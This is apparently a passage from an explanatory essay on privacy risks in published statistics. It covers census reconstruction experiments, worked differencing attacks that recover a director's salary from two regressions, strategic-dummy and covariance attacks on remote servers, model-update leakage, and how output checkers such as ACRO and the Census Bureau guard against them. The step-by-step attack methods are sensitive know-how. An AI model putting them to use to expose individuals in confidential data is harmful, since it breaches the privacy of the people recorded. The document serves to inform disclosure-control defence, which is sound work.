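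The team had first run the experiment with 32 tables, leaving out two tables of race. Those 32 tables left a single solution for 65% of blocks, covering 82.9 million people. Adding the two race tables determined the records of another 14.3 million. The team never used household tables, and any further tables can only reduce the remaining uncertainty.

Swapping had changed some records before the Bureau made its tables, so the team also compared its reconstruction with the original census answers. The reconstruction matched 91.9% of them on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% when exact age also had to match.

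### Putting names to the records

A reconstructed record has no name on it. Re-identification means linking a nameless record, reconstructed or not, to a particular person, usually through another file that contains names. Abowd and Schmutte recount that when Netflix released customers' film ratings in 2006 with the names removed, two researchers identified many of the customers by comparing the ratings with public reviews on another website.

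Abowd and colleagues linked their reconstruction to two files containing names. The first came from four commercial data companies and was of poor quality, with only 106.3 million of its 286.7 million usable records agreeing with a census record on person, block, sex and age band. The second was an extract from the census itself, without race or ethnicity, used to show what an attacker with excellent information could do. For each named person, the team looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the person, and checked them against the person's census answers.

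With the commercial file, the attack matched 166.1 million people and was right about 68.5 million (41.2%). With the census-quality file, it matched 267.8 million and was right about 208.5 million (77.9%).

### Matches that a guesser would also get

Much of the dispute over these figures comes from confusing three claims: that an attacker can rebuild the records, that she can match them to names, and that she learns something about a person that she could not have guessed otherwise. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

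Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that chance would do about as well as the Bureau's reconstruction. The Bureau had announced its matches without saying how many a guesser would get. Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper inflated the success of chance by letting one common kind of record match many people. But the Bureau team's own comparison supports the objection as far as the national totals go. The team compared its reconstruction with two guessing rules. One assigns everybody in a block the most common race and ethnicity there, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's mix. The figures below are the share of attempted matches that were right. The "most exposed" are people who are the only ones of their sex and age band in the block, who differ from the block's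 most common group, and whose block has only one solution.

| Method | Everyone, commercial names | Everyone, census-quality names | Most exposed, commercial names | Most exposed, census-quality names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Commonest group in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| In proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

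When the names came from commercial data, guessing the most common group produced 76.3 million correct matches, compared with 68.5 million from the reconstruction. The headline figure of 68.5 million confirmed people therefore does not measure harm.

The last two columns give the Bureau team's answer. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "White" for everyone is right nine times out of ten, and the guess would be just as good if any one of the nine had not filled in the form. It is wrong only for the Asian resident, whose race can be learned from the tables only through her own answer. Abowd and colleagues therefore count an inference as a breach of confidentiality when it depends on the person's own record being in the data. The most exposed group had 3.36 million people. With the census-quality names, the attack found a match for 2.42 million of them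 and was correct for 2.30 million.

The remaining 0.95 million had no match, apparently because swapping had moved their records, so the old method protected more than a quarter of the group. Stronger swapping would not have helped enough. When the team swapped half of all households, the attack was still right about at least 76% of the exposed people it matched, compared with only 22% under the Bureau's 2020 method, which adds noise under differential privacy.

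This seems to me the most convincing part of the experiment, though it covers about one resident in a hundred and reveals their race, which neighbours often know. Abowd and colleagues say they used race as an illustration and that household tables could reveal whether a child is adopted or a couple is of the same sex, but they did not run that attack.

### Many solutions, or one

*Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023), by Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, questions whether an attacker can reconstruct the records, because many different lists of records usually fit the same tables and the attacker cannot tell which is real.

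The number of solutions is a poor guide to how well people are protected. Only two lists fit the block of five people, but the only complete record they share is the woman of 34. In a block of 200, two lists might differ only in which of two neighbours is Black and which is White, and a reader would then be certain of the other 198 records. Abowd and colleagues therefore measured how much the solutions can differ. The objection is strong in blocks where they can differ a lot. In the worst 5% of blocks, which hold 53 million people, up to 42% of the records could differ from the real ones. The objection doesn't apply to blocks with a single solution.

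### Ranking the reconstructed records

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that starts with a table of random records and adjusts it little by little until its statistics come close to the published ones. Because many lists fit those statistics, Dick and colleagues run the program 100 times from different starting points and rank each kind of record by how often it appears. On the block of five people, the woman of 34 would appear in nearly every run and the man of 81 in perhaps half. The program is a heuristic, and Dick and colleagues say they have no formal evidence that it samples the possible lists fairly.

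The real census records are confidential, so the researchers tested the method on synthetic records that the Bureau had released to resemble the 2010 ones, using 50 tracts and 300 blocks. An ordinary desktop computer was enough. They measured the share of the top-ranked kinds of record that exist in the data. For tracts, ignoring which block a person lived in, this share stayed above 90% when the list of candidates was half as long as the list of distinct records.

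The program beat guessing from other people's records, whether they came from the same county, the same state or the whole country. It lost to a much stronger method that used a random half of the tract's own records to predict the other half. When the program started from that same half, it beat this method too. So the published statistics contain information about the particular people in the tract beyond what anyone could infer from the people around them.

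The program did better still on survey data from the five largest states, with 16 to 21 columns per person. Dick and colleagues released only counts for pairs of columns (5,154 to 9,137 figures per dataset) or for sets of three columns. At every point in the ranking, well over 80% of the candidates were real. Researchers often release tables of two or three columns, but they rarely release every possible table or leave the small cells in.

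Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, reran the census experiments with the original code and counted how many people share each kind of record, which Dick and colleagues had not done. The highest-ranked records were the most common ones. The correlation between a record's frequency in the data and its frequency in the reconstructions was between 0.71 and 0.99. If several hundred residents of a large block have the same sex, age, race and ethnicity, nobody can tell which of them a record belongs to. The people at risk are those with rare records, which make up about 10% of records at block level and rank at the bottom, mixed with records that match nobody. The reconstructions contained between 4 and 48 times as many non-existent kinds of record as there were real kinds in the data, and a kind that appeared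 only once was almost never real.

The invented records matter less than those multiples suggest. From a random start, 100 runs of 1,000 records each produce 100,000 records for a tract of perhaps 4,000 people. Many of them should be expected to be wrong, but an attacker who used only the top of the list would not see those. The finding about ordinary people is harder to answer. Sánchez and colleagues report that Dick and colleagues responded that a record's contents are not private just because several people have the same record. If two married men of 46 have the same race, education and income, an attacker who reconstructs their common record learns both incomes without needing to know which man is which.

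That is logically right, but Sánchez and colleagues point out that it works only if no other man with the same public details has a different income, the data cover everybody, and the reconstruction doesn't itself produce several incomes for men of that description. They think the last condition fails, and they say that Dick and colleagues offered the two men as an invented example. On the evidence so far, an attacker can use the ranking to learn which kinds of people live in a tract more accurately than she could with a good guess, but nobody has shown that it helps her find a particular unusual person. Abowd and colleagues did show that an attacker can find such people in small blocks, using a different method.

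### Certain facts from sparse tables

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-then-Verify*, looked for single facts that must be true instead of trying to rebuild whole blocks. They used household records, which have ten columns, including tenure, household size, type of household, and the householder's age and race. Person records have four. The census publishes 621 household counts per block, too few to determine all those details. Liu and colleagues tried 500 blocks, most with about ten households, and found that at least two sets of records fit the counts for every block, so they could not reconstruct any block with certainty.

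In their method, the solver first generates up to 100 different lists that fit the tables, and the program keeps only the statements that hold in all of them, such as "exactly one household here rents, has four members and has a householder under 25". For each remaining statement, the program then has the solver search for a list that fits the tables but makes the statement false. If no such list exists, the statement is certain. In the block of five, "exactly one resident is 58" would pass this test and "exactly one resident is 81" would fail it.

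Eight of the ten columns could single out at least one household with certainty in about 40% of the blocks, and six columns could do so in over 80%.

| Columns known with certainty | Households singled out, of 4,930 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,328 |
| 7 | 908 |
| 8 | 484 |
| 9 | 168 |
| 10 | 13 |

Few of these facts would have been easy to guess. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that each statement would hold for a random set of households from the same tract or state. The median probability was generally below 2%, and none reached 50%. As in the earlier work, the underlying records were synthetic, so the experiment exposed no real people. Liu and colleagues also did not try to attach names to the records.

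They also deleted some of the published counts to see which ones the attack depended on. In the blocks of exactly ten households, the attack could single out 669 households by six columns when it had the full tables. Deleting the counts of one reduced this to 249, and deleting the zeros, which make up 91% of the counts, reduced it to 460. Deleting both reduced it to 47, and no household could then be singled out by nine or ten columns. Each zero helps an attacker by ruling something out. UK LLC's refusal to release zeros therefore makes sense when a reader has many tables, even if it can look fussy for a single one.

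A research environment with a threshold of ten would have released almost none of the block tables behind these attacks. That prevents the easiest attacks, but reconstruction is still possible, because Dinur and Nissim's random subsets each contain about half the database and would pass any practical threshold. Research environments do have the advantage of releasing few figures. A project that releases 2,000 figures about 100,000 patients has published one for every fifty patients, compared with about sixteen per person in the census experiment. This advantage shrinks when a team repeatedly analyses a small group. For 300 patients with a rare disease, tables broken down by age, drug and outcome would reach the census ratio after 4,800 independent figures, and several projects working on the same patients could reach it together.

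## Recovering records from regression results

A regression describes how an outcome varies with other quantities. If a researcher fits salary to length of service, the result may be as short as "£20,000 plus £1,000 for each year". These two figures, a constant and a slope, are the coefficients. The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Every record influences both coefficients, so subtracting one published slope from another does not give anybody's salary. Output checkers therefore usually worry less about regressions than about tables. Preen and colleagues reproduce a classification by Ritchie and others that labels regression coefficients "safe" and means and totals "unsafe".

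That label suits most regressions, but some are tables in another form, and most come with extra figures from which a reader can calculate totals.

### Regressions that are really tables

Suppose a researcher regresses salary on two yes/no variables, "urban" and "woman", and adds their product, which is 1 only for urban women. She reports

salary = 26,000 + 4,000 × urban + 15,000 × woman − 17,000 × urban × woman.

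The regression has four coefficients for four groups of people, so a reader can rebuild the table of group means. A model with a coefficient for every combination of its categories is called saturated. Rural men earn £26,000 on average, urban men £30,000, rural women £41,000 and urban women £28,000. If the data include only one rural woman, £41,000 is her salary. With 200 people, the regression has 196 residual degrees of freedom, well above the usual minimum of ten.

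The standard errors, which researchers print to show how uncertain each coefficient is, can also reveal the group sizes. Suppose the residual standard error (the typical size of the regression's errors) is £5,000. The constant's standard error is £5,000 divided by the square root of the number of rural men, so if it is £707, there are 50 rural men. The standard error for "woman" is £5,000 × √(1/50 + 1/*n*), where *n* is the number of rural women. If the paper prints £5,050, *n* is 1.

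In the 2014 working paper *Operationalising 'safe statistics'*, Ritchie considers a category with a single member and argues that nothing in the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) would alert a reader to this. That is true when a paper reports only the t-statistic, but not when it also reports the residual standard error and the model is saturated.

Ronning, Bleninger and colleagues (2010) warn in *Remote Access* that a saturated logit model, which predicts a yes/no outcome, can reproduce a table of frequencies, and that a Poisson regression can do the same for counts. A researcher could therefore get a table a checker had refused by requesting it as a regression. According to Ritchie's guide, saturation is likely to be a problem only with one or two yes/no variables, since three already require eight coefficients. Checkers can deal with saturation by applying the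 threshold to every group the coefficients describe.

### Subtracting one regression from another

Ordinary regressions have far fewer coefficients than groups. To attack them, a reader needs the covariance matrix of the coefficients, which statistical software produces automatically. It contains the square of each standard error and a measure of how the errors in each pair of coefficients move together.

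Write each person's explanatory values as a row *x* that begins with a 1 for the constant. Stack the rows into a matrix *X* and the outcomes into a column *Y*. The least-squares coefficients are

*b* = (*X′X*)⁻¹*X′Y*.

*X′X* is a square grid of sums over all the records. It holds the number of people, the total of each explanatory variable, and the totals of their squares and products. *X′Y* holds the total of the outcome and the totals of its products with each variable. Taking the inverse mixes all these sums together, so subtracting coefficients achieves little. But the covariance matrix is

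*V* = *s*²(*X′X*)⁻¹,

where *s*² is the residual variance, the square of the residual standard error. A reader with *b*, *V* and *s*² can therefore undo the mixing:

*X′X* = *s*²*V*⁻¹ and *X′Y* = (*X′X*)*b*.

These are totals, so a reader can subtract one from another, as with payrolls. If two samples are identical except that one has an extra record with values *x* and outcome *y*, their *X′X* matrices differ by *x′x* and their *X′Y* vectors differ by *x′y*. Because *x* begins with 1, the first row of *x′x* is *x* and the first entry of *x′y* is *y*, so the reader can recover the whole record.

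A researcher regresses salary, in thousands of pounds, on years of service for the 13 staff of a firm. She then drops the director as an outlier and runs the regression again.

| Released figure | All 13 staff | Without the director |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 20 |
| Slope | 4 | 1 |
| Residual variance | 576 | 33 |
| Variance of the constant | 199.3846 | 12.5 |
| Covariance of constant and slope | −22.1538 | −1.5 |
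| Variance of the slope | 3.164835 | 0.230769 |

Both regressions have at least ten residual degrees of freedom. With one explanatory variable, the reader does not have to invert a matrix. Dividing the covariance of the constant and the slope by the variance of the slope and changing the sign gives the average length of service, which is 7 years for the 13 staff and 6.5 years for the 12. Dividing the variance of the constant by the variance of the slope gives the average squared length of service. The salary total is the number of staff times the constant, plus their total years of service times the slope. For all 13 staff, this is 13 × 6 + 91 × 4 = 442.

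| Total | All 13 staff | Without the director | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Years of service | 91 | 78 | 13 |
| Squared years of service | 819 | 650 | 169 |
| Salary (£000) | 442 | 318 | 124 |
| Service × salary | 3,822 | 2,210 | 1,612 |

The director has 13 years' service and earns £124,000. The other two differences confirm these figures, since 13² is 169 and 13 × 124 is 1,612.

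In a 2014 paper, Ritchie dismisses this use of the covariance matrix because the difference between the two regressions is still a weighted sum. However, every entry in a regression has the same weight, one divided by the residual variance. Software prints that variance, and a reader who knows the number of people doesn't need it, as the divisions above show.

Leaving out two people does not protect them either. Suppose the researcher also drops a colleague with 4 years' service and a salary of £30,000. The reader learns that the two missing lengths of service add up to 17 and their squares to 185, and only 13 and 4 fit. In thousands of pounds, total salary falls by 154 and the sum of service times salary falls by 1,732, which together give both salaries. This works with any number of explanatory variables, provided the two people differ in at least one of them. With three people missing,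 many solutions fit, but most of them are not whole numbers.

### Four significant digits

Researchers seldom publish seven digits, but rounding barely slows the attack. If the researcher rounds every figure to four significant digits, the reader calculates 90.98 and 77.99 total years of service. Service is recorded in whole years, so the true totals must be 91 and 78. The coefficients could each be off by up to half a unit in the last digit, so the reader can place the director's salary within about £150 of £124,000.

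If the same director worked in a company with 99,999 other people, whose average service, spread of service and fitted line matched those of the 12 staff, both regressions would give a constant of 20.00 and a slope of 1.000. Rounding would leave each total salary bill uncertain by up to £825,000, so the difference between them could be wrong by up to £1.65 million in either direction. A reader could no longer learn anything about the director from the coefficients.

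The residual variance still narrows down the director's salary. It was 33.00 without the director and is 33.08 with the director, so the sum of squared errors rose by between about 7,030 and 9,030. The director alone caused this increase, which means the director's salary is between £84,000 and £95,000 from the fitted line. The line predicts £33,000 for someone with 13 years' service. A reader who knows that the director has served that long can therefore put the salary between £117,000 and £128,000.

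An ordinary employee whose salary is £5,000 off the regression line would add only 25 to the sum, and the rounding hides anything below about 1,000. Rounding to four digits can therefore protect nearly everybody in a large sample and still expose an extreme outlier, the kind of person researchers leave out.

### Variables built to expose one record

A user who can choose her own variables needs only one regression to recover a record. On a remote server, where users submit regressions without seeing the records, she can construct a variable that singles out her target's record. Philipp Bleninger, Jörg Drechsler and Gerd Ronning tested two ways of doing this in Domingo-Ferrer and Torra's *Privacy in statistical databases* (2011), a special issue of a statistics journal.

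A strategic dummy is a variable that is 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Its coefficient affects only the target's fitted value, so least squares fits that record exactly. With no other variables, the constant is everyone else's average outcome, and the constant plus the dummy's coefficient is the target's outcome. Adding ordinary variables disguises the request, but the target's record is still fitted exactly.

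The artificial outlier avoids an obvious dummy. If the user knows that the target firm has 250 employees, she asks the server for a new variable,

*z* = 1 / (|employees − 250| + 0.0001).

This is 10,000 for the target and at most about 1 for every other firm, unless another firm also has exactly 250 employees. The target's point is so far from the rest that the fitted line passes almost exactly through it, so the line's prediction for the target is nearly the true value.

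Bleninger and his co-authors used a 2007 survey of 12,814 German establishments and treated turnover as the secret value. They took each establishment in turn as the target and checked whether the user's background knowledge matched only that establishment. The table gives the share of establishments for which it did.

| What the user knows | All 12,814 | Largest 10% | Largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
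| Exact number of employees | 3.4% | 33.5% | 96.9% |
| Exact number of employees and federal state | 15.9% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Number of employees within 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| The same, plus state, legal form and industry | 65.8% | 89.5% | 95.3% |

The regression gave an establishment's exact turnover when it was the only one that matched the facts, but when several matched, it gave their average, which was often far from the target's turnover. The user can tell which happened by asking for the mean of the dummy, which is 1/12,814 if only one establishment matched. The last row is the most worrying, because a user could find all four facts in public records.

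Bleninger and his co-authors say agencies can easily block the attack once they know about it, for example by refusing any yes/no variable with fewer than three ones. That rule stops the simple version, but a user could run one regression with a dummy for 20 firms and another with a dummy for the same 20 plus the target. Each regression gives its group's average, from which the user can work out the group's total. Subtracting one total from the other gives the target's value, just as the tracker did with the college salaries.

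Ronning and colleagues suggest stricter rules, including a ban on variables centred on a chosen value and on dummies made from continuous variables. They also expect statistical offices to become reluctant to allow detailed regions and industries as explanatory variables, which would considerably hinder honest researchers. Ronning later extended the analysis of strategic dummies to logit, probit and count models.

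Results that a server returns for each record are riskier still. A residual is the difference between the true value and the prediction, so publishing the residual and the prediction discloses the true value. In a yes/no model, the sign of the residual is enough. *Disclosure risk from factor scores* (Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning, 2014) uses the German survey again to show that a user can recover sensitive values from individual factor scores. Factor analysis usually returns these scores, even though the researcher wants the factor loadings, which seem harmless.

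### Many regressions about the same people

A reader who knows some characteristics of everyone in the data can attack without any special variables. Suppose she knows the age group, sex and smoking status of 300 patients, along with other public details, and wants to know who has a certain diagnosis. She can calculate *X′X* herself, so a released regression of diagnosis on those characteristics gives her *X′Y*, whose entries are counts such as "14 smokers have the diagnosis". Each count is an equation about a known subset of patients, which is the form of answer Dinur and Nissim's attack needs.

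Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2013), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, showed that many releases that do not look linear, including logistic regressions and the error rates of classifiers, can be rewritten this way. At a logistic regression's best-fitting coefficients, the smokers' predicted probabilities add up to the actual number of smokers with the diagnosis. The reader can calculate these probabilities from the coefficients, so she gets the same count of 14. The paper analyses the release of the same statistic for every set of *k* characteristics out of a larger number *d*.

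The number of regressions matters less than the number of different variables in them. With 40 known characteristics, a reader gets at most 41 independent equations from exact linear or logistic regressions, however many the researchers run, because a characteristic gives the same count in every regression that includes it. But 40 characteristics form 780 pairs, and if the researchers also include products of pairs, such as "smoker and over 60", the reader could get more equations than there are patients (300).

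Users of DataSHIELD, a set of R packages for analysing confidential data held at several sites, can supply the equations themselves. Preen and colleagues describe it as replacing human output checking with a restricted set of commands, so that users never see the records. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) found in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* that a few basic functions were enough to reconstruct protected data. The user must be able to obtain means and covariances, and to create columns of known numbers on the data holder's machine.

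Suppose that the server holds the blood pressures of 100 patients. The user creates a column *v* containing the numbers 1 to 100 and asks for its covariance with blood pressure. From the covariance and the two means she can work out

*v*₁*y*₁ + *v*₂*y*₂ + … + *v*₁₀₀*y*₁₀₀,

where the *y*s are the blood pressures. A hundred such columns, none of them a combination of the others, give a hundred equations and therefore every patient's blood pressure. Every answer rests on all 100 patients, so a threshold does not stop the attack. Huth and colleagues report that it also withstood defences that add random noise.

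### Whether regression coefficients are safe

Ritchie has long defended the "safe" label. Ritchie (2011), in *Disclosure control for regression outputs*, which first circulated in 2006, examines what happens when a researcher adds records to a regression. He concludes that a reader can recover the new outcomes only if she knows the explanatory values of everyone else in the sample, apart from special cases such as regressions with only yes/no variables. In his 2014 paper, he explains that "safe" means the dangerous cases are too unlikely to justify a checker's time, and that a checker who does not study every coefficient has more time for tables. Ritchie (2019), in *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, still finds no substantive risk "in realistic environments".

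In 2004, ONS adopted a rule that researchers should leave at least one coefficient out of each published regression. The omitted coefficient may be the constant, which few readers care about. In a 2011 paper, Ritchie considers a regression "completely non-disclosive" once a researcher has left out a coefficient that readers cannot work out and that is not independent of the other variables. He says simple rules like this one helped cut the target time for clearing results from two weeks to two days.

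His algebra is right for coefficients and means, but it leaves out the standard errors. In the firm with 13 staff, suppose the researcher hides the constant and publishes only the number of staff, the slope, its variance and the residual variance. Dividing the residual variance by the variance of the slope gives the sum of squared distances from average service, which is 182 with the director and 143 without. The increase of 39 equals 12/13 of the director's own squared distance from the others' average, so that distance is 6.5 years. With salaries in thousands of pounds, multiplying 182 and 143 by their slopes gives 728 and 143. The increase of 585 equals 12/13 of the director's distance in service multiplied by the distance in salary, so the salary distance is £97,500. If the paper also reports that the other 12 people earn £26,500 on average, the reader gets £124,000 again. She can rule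 out a salary £97,500 below the average, because it would be negative.

American research data centres rely less on the type of statistic. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) gives the example of a researcher who runs a regression on all adults in a survey and then again on homeowners only. The non-homeowners are an implicit sample, the group left over when one released sample is subtracted from a larger one that contains it. The researcher must report how many people it contains and, for business data, whether a few firms dominate it. The Bureau exempts cases where the researcher calculates different estimates for the sample and the subsample, such as by using two models with different variables.

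That exemption is too broad. Suppose the researcher regresses salary on service for all 13 staff and then salary on age for everyone but the director. The two models have no coefficients in common apart from the constant. But if the researcher releases the covariance matrix for each, a reader can calculate the total salary in each sample, and the difference is the director's salary. Checkers would need to compare the outcome variables and the samples as well as the estimates. The Bureau does let its reviewers ask for full statistics when they have special concerns.

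Ritchie's "safe" label is much easier to defend for an ordinary published table, which gives coefficients and standard errors, than for a release that includes the covariance matrix. A regression with ten coefficients has ten standard errors, but its covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries, so a reader of the table lacks 45 of the numbers that the exact attack uses. The reader must also know that the two samples differ by only one or two records, and the sample must be small enough for rounding not to matter. These conditions can easily hold when a paper reports a simple regression on a few dozen firms with and without an outlier, but they seldom hold for a national survey.

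The conclusion also depends on assuming that researchers are honest. In his 2014 paper, Ritchie acknowledges that people can manipulate regressions to expose a chosen value, but he knows of no researcher in any country who has done it. He argues that someone with access to the data would have easier ways to steal it that leave a less obvious trail, and that vetting should deal with such people. This is reasonable where researchers can already see the records, but much weaker for remote servers, whose users may have no other way to get the data. Ritchie accepts that contrived regressions could be a concern for systems that release regression results automatically.

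### Trained models as outputs

A machine-learning model trained on patient records is also a set of fitted coefficients, but it may have millions of them, too many for a checker to inspect by eye. The degrees-of-freedom check is of little use here, because many neural networks have more weights than training records and still work well on new patients. Some models also contain the records outright. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up similar cases, so its file holds the training data. A support vector machine stores some of the training records as part of its formula. A decision tree sorts people into groups, and a group containing one person is equivalent to a table cell with a count of one.

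The British project GRAIMATTER made recommendations for research environments that want to release such models (Jefferson and colleagues, 2022). They cover testing a model with simulated attacks before release and, alternatively, keeping it inside the environment and letting outsiders send it queries. One common test, membership inference, tries to tell whether a particular person was in the training data, often by using the model's greater confidence about cases it was trained on. If a model was trained only on patients with HIV, confirming that somebody was in the data also discloses their diagnosis. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes software that warns researchers about risky training settings and runs simulated attacks on the finished model.

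Differencing also works on models. Suppose that a model predicts salary, in thousands of pounds, as 20 plus 1 for each year of service, and its developer updates it with only the director's record. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. One step of size 0.001 raises the constant by 0.091 and the slope by 1.183. Anyone with both versions can divide 1.183 by 0.091 to get the director's 13 years of service. Dividing 0.091 by the step size gives 91, so the salary is £91,000 above the predicted £33,000. Ordinary training mixes many records over many steps, which makes this calculation much harder.

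Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, tested what an attacker could recover from a fully trained model, given its weights and every training record except one. For models such as logistic regression, a formula recovers the missing record. For neural networks that classify small images, they trained a second network that reconstructed the missing image from the weights. Few real attackers know all the other records. But somebody who takes part in a small study with colleagues may know most of them, and a research environment that releases a retrained model each time a few patients join gives outsiders pairs of models trained on nearly the same data.

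## How output checkers keep account of earlier releases

Differencing subtracts one released mean or regression from another, and different checkers may have approved the two releases months apart. To prevent differencing, a checker would have to compare each new result with the earlier ones. Practice varies between countries, and nobody does this completely.

*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, explains why checkers cannot compare a new table with every past or future table that a reader might combine it with. Future tables do not exist yet, and the number of combinations of past ones soon becomes unmanageable. If an archive holds 1,000 results, comparing a new one with each of them takes 1,000 comparisons. But the new result might also expose somebody when combined with two or more old ones, and 1,000 results form 499,500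 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

Software making these comparisons would also need to know what the variables mean. Suppose one result puts the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23 at €25,000, and another puts it at €35,000 for people aged 18 to 24. Then someone aged 24 must earn €35,000. But if the surveys took place some months apart, people have had birthdays and pay rises in between, so the conclusion is only probable. Statistical offices therefore pick what they consider a "reasonable" set of earlier results to check, such as recent ones by the same researcher.

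### Looking back only on suspicion

In a 2015 paper with Richard Welpton, Ritchie answers "In general no" to whether checkers should look at earlier releases, with an exception when they suspect several releases of nearly identical results. He also advises checkers to give earlier approvals very little weight when deciding on a new result, unless the organisation treats them as precedents.

This fits his general view that a checker should release a result unless somebody can describe a plausible chain of events through which it would expose a person. He objects to "what if?" reasoning because someone can always suggest another possibility, however many a researcher disproves. An unknown earlier table is one such what-if. But differencing leaves no trace in the new result, so a checker who sees the mean pay of 15 villagers cannot describe how combining it with the mean for 16 would expose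 someone unless she knows that the mean for 16 was released last month.

Software does not keep account of earlier releases. Preen and colleagues built ACRO, a free package that checks results as researchers produce them. The researcher types the usual command for a table or regression with "acro" in front. The package runs the command, checks each table cell for dominance and against a threshold (ten by default), and checks the residual degrees of freedom in regressions. It marks each result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. A pass means only that the result has passed the minimum checks that staff would otherwise do by hand.

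ACRO does not check for differencing between tables, and Preen and colleagues give two reasons. Organisations' own rules for such checks are often unclear or incomplete, so programmers have no definite rule to implement. ACRO also assesses each result when the command runs, whereas comparing results afterwards would require the researcher to find the other outputs and supply much more information. Older programs from Statistics Netherlands can protect linked tables, but only after someone writes a formal description of each one. That is worth doing for an office that publishes the same tables every year, but not for a researcher who makes a table once.

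ACRO does save each session's commands and results in a file. A future tool could use those files as its archive.

### Naming the people in between

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC) are secure laboratories that the U.S. Census Bureau runs with partner institutions. Here researchers have to do the comparing. Anyone who wants to release a result must list the implicit samples it creates:

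- within the same request;
- between this request and earlier releases;
- between the project and other published data, including official tables and the results of other projects.

Each implicit sample, and each category in it, must contain at least three people or firms, the same minimum as for an ordinary sample. That is below the usual British threshold of ten, but the Bureau tests the implicit samples directly.

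The Bureau gives the example of a researcher who has released results for all 100 firms in a dataset, for the 48 that have employees and for the 30 that are large. A reader can work out that 52 firms have no employees and 70 are small, but not how many of the large firms have employees. If the researcher then releases results for the 27 large firms with employees, the reader can fill in the whole table of firms by size and whether they have employees.

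| | With employees | Without employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Small firms | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The three large firms without employees are now an implicit sample, although nobody asked for results about them. The group just meets the minimum of three firms, so the release depends on whether one firm dominates it, under a percentage limit that the Bureau keeps secret.

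A reader can isolate these three firms by subtracting the 27 from the 30, so the problem arises with whichever sample is released second. The Bureau advises researchers not to publish results for samples that may still change, because a slightly different sample could make all the later results unreleasable.

The U.S. Census Bureau recognises an implicit sample only where one sample contains the other. If each contains people that the other lacks, which the Bureau calls "two-way traffic", it requires no check. That is sensible when each sample has hundreds of people that the other lacks, but not when each has only one. Suppose a researcher replaces one worker in a small sample with another and releases the total pay both times. Subtracting one total from the other gives the difference between the two workers' pay, so either worker can calculate the other's pay from her own.

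Researchers must also compare their tables with official publications. The Bureau will not release a table cell that it has already suppressed in an official table, and researchers must find out for themselves which cells those are. If a planned table resembles an official one, they must use the official figures, start from data to which the Bureau has added noise, or persuade reviewers that the tables differ enough. The Bureau also warns against comments in program code such as "Only a few observations were dropped here", from which a reader would learn that two samples are almost the same.

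### Counting estimates

The rules on implicit samples protect small groups, but someone could still reconstruct records from many results that each cover a large group. The Bureau therefore also keeps a running count of the estimates released from the same sample or related samples. A disclosure avoidance officer can approve most requests alone, but must consult the Disclosure Review Board, which sets the rules, if the count goes above 5,000 or if the main sample has fewer than 30 people, households or firms per estimate. The board can still approve these requests.

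| What the researcher releases | How much it adds to the count |
|---|---|
| A mean or coefficient with its standard error | 1 |
| Another standard error for the same coefficient, calculated differently | ½ |
| A test statistic | 1 |
| One entry in a covariance matrix | 1 |
| The size of a sample, however many tables repeat it | 1 |
| A curve drawn through 40 points | 40 |
| A confidence interval that readers could calculate from released figures | 0 |
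| The sign and significance of a coefficient | usually 0 |

Checkers count a corrected estimate again, since a reader may have both versions. Releasing the full covariance matrix for a regression with ten coefficients raises the count from 10 to 55. This discourages researchers from releasing the figures that readers need to turn a regression back into totals.

The ratio depends on which sample is the main one. If a researcher analyses men and women only separately, each group has its own ratio. If she analyses everyone and then several subgroups, all the estimates usually count against the full sample. This could hide heavy use of a small subgroup, so officers check for such use. In one of the Bureau's examples, a researcher produces one table about 500,000 people and 100 regression estimates about 500 of them, and the request goes to the board. A person who answers a survey every year for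 five years counts once, unless the researcher reports results by year.

Reporting sign and significance means stating only whether a coefficient is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant, meaning too far from zero for chance to be a likely explanation. Researchers usually mark three levels of significance with stars. In the U.S. Census Bureau's example, a table can give the effect of firm size on sales as "+\*" instead of 2.34 with a standard error of 0.567. This gives the reader an inequality instead of an equation, because it shows that the coefficient is some number of standard errors above zero but not how large the standard error is. A sign with zero to three stars allows eight possible entries, compared with thousands of possible four-digit numbers.

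The Bureau therefore generally does not count these results. A researcher who releases nothing else only has to report the size of each sample and need not examine implicit samples. Enough inequalities can still narrow down a secret, as the rounded payrolls did, so an officer can send a very large batch to the board. But a statement such as "The results are similar" reveals something about the size of an estimate, so the Bureau treats it as if the researcher had released the numbers.

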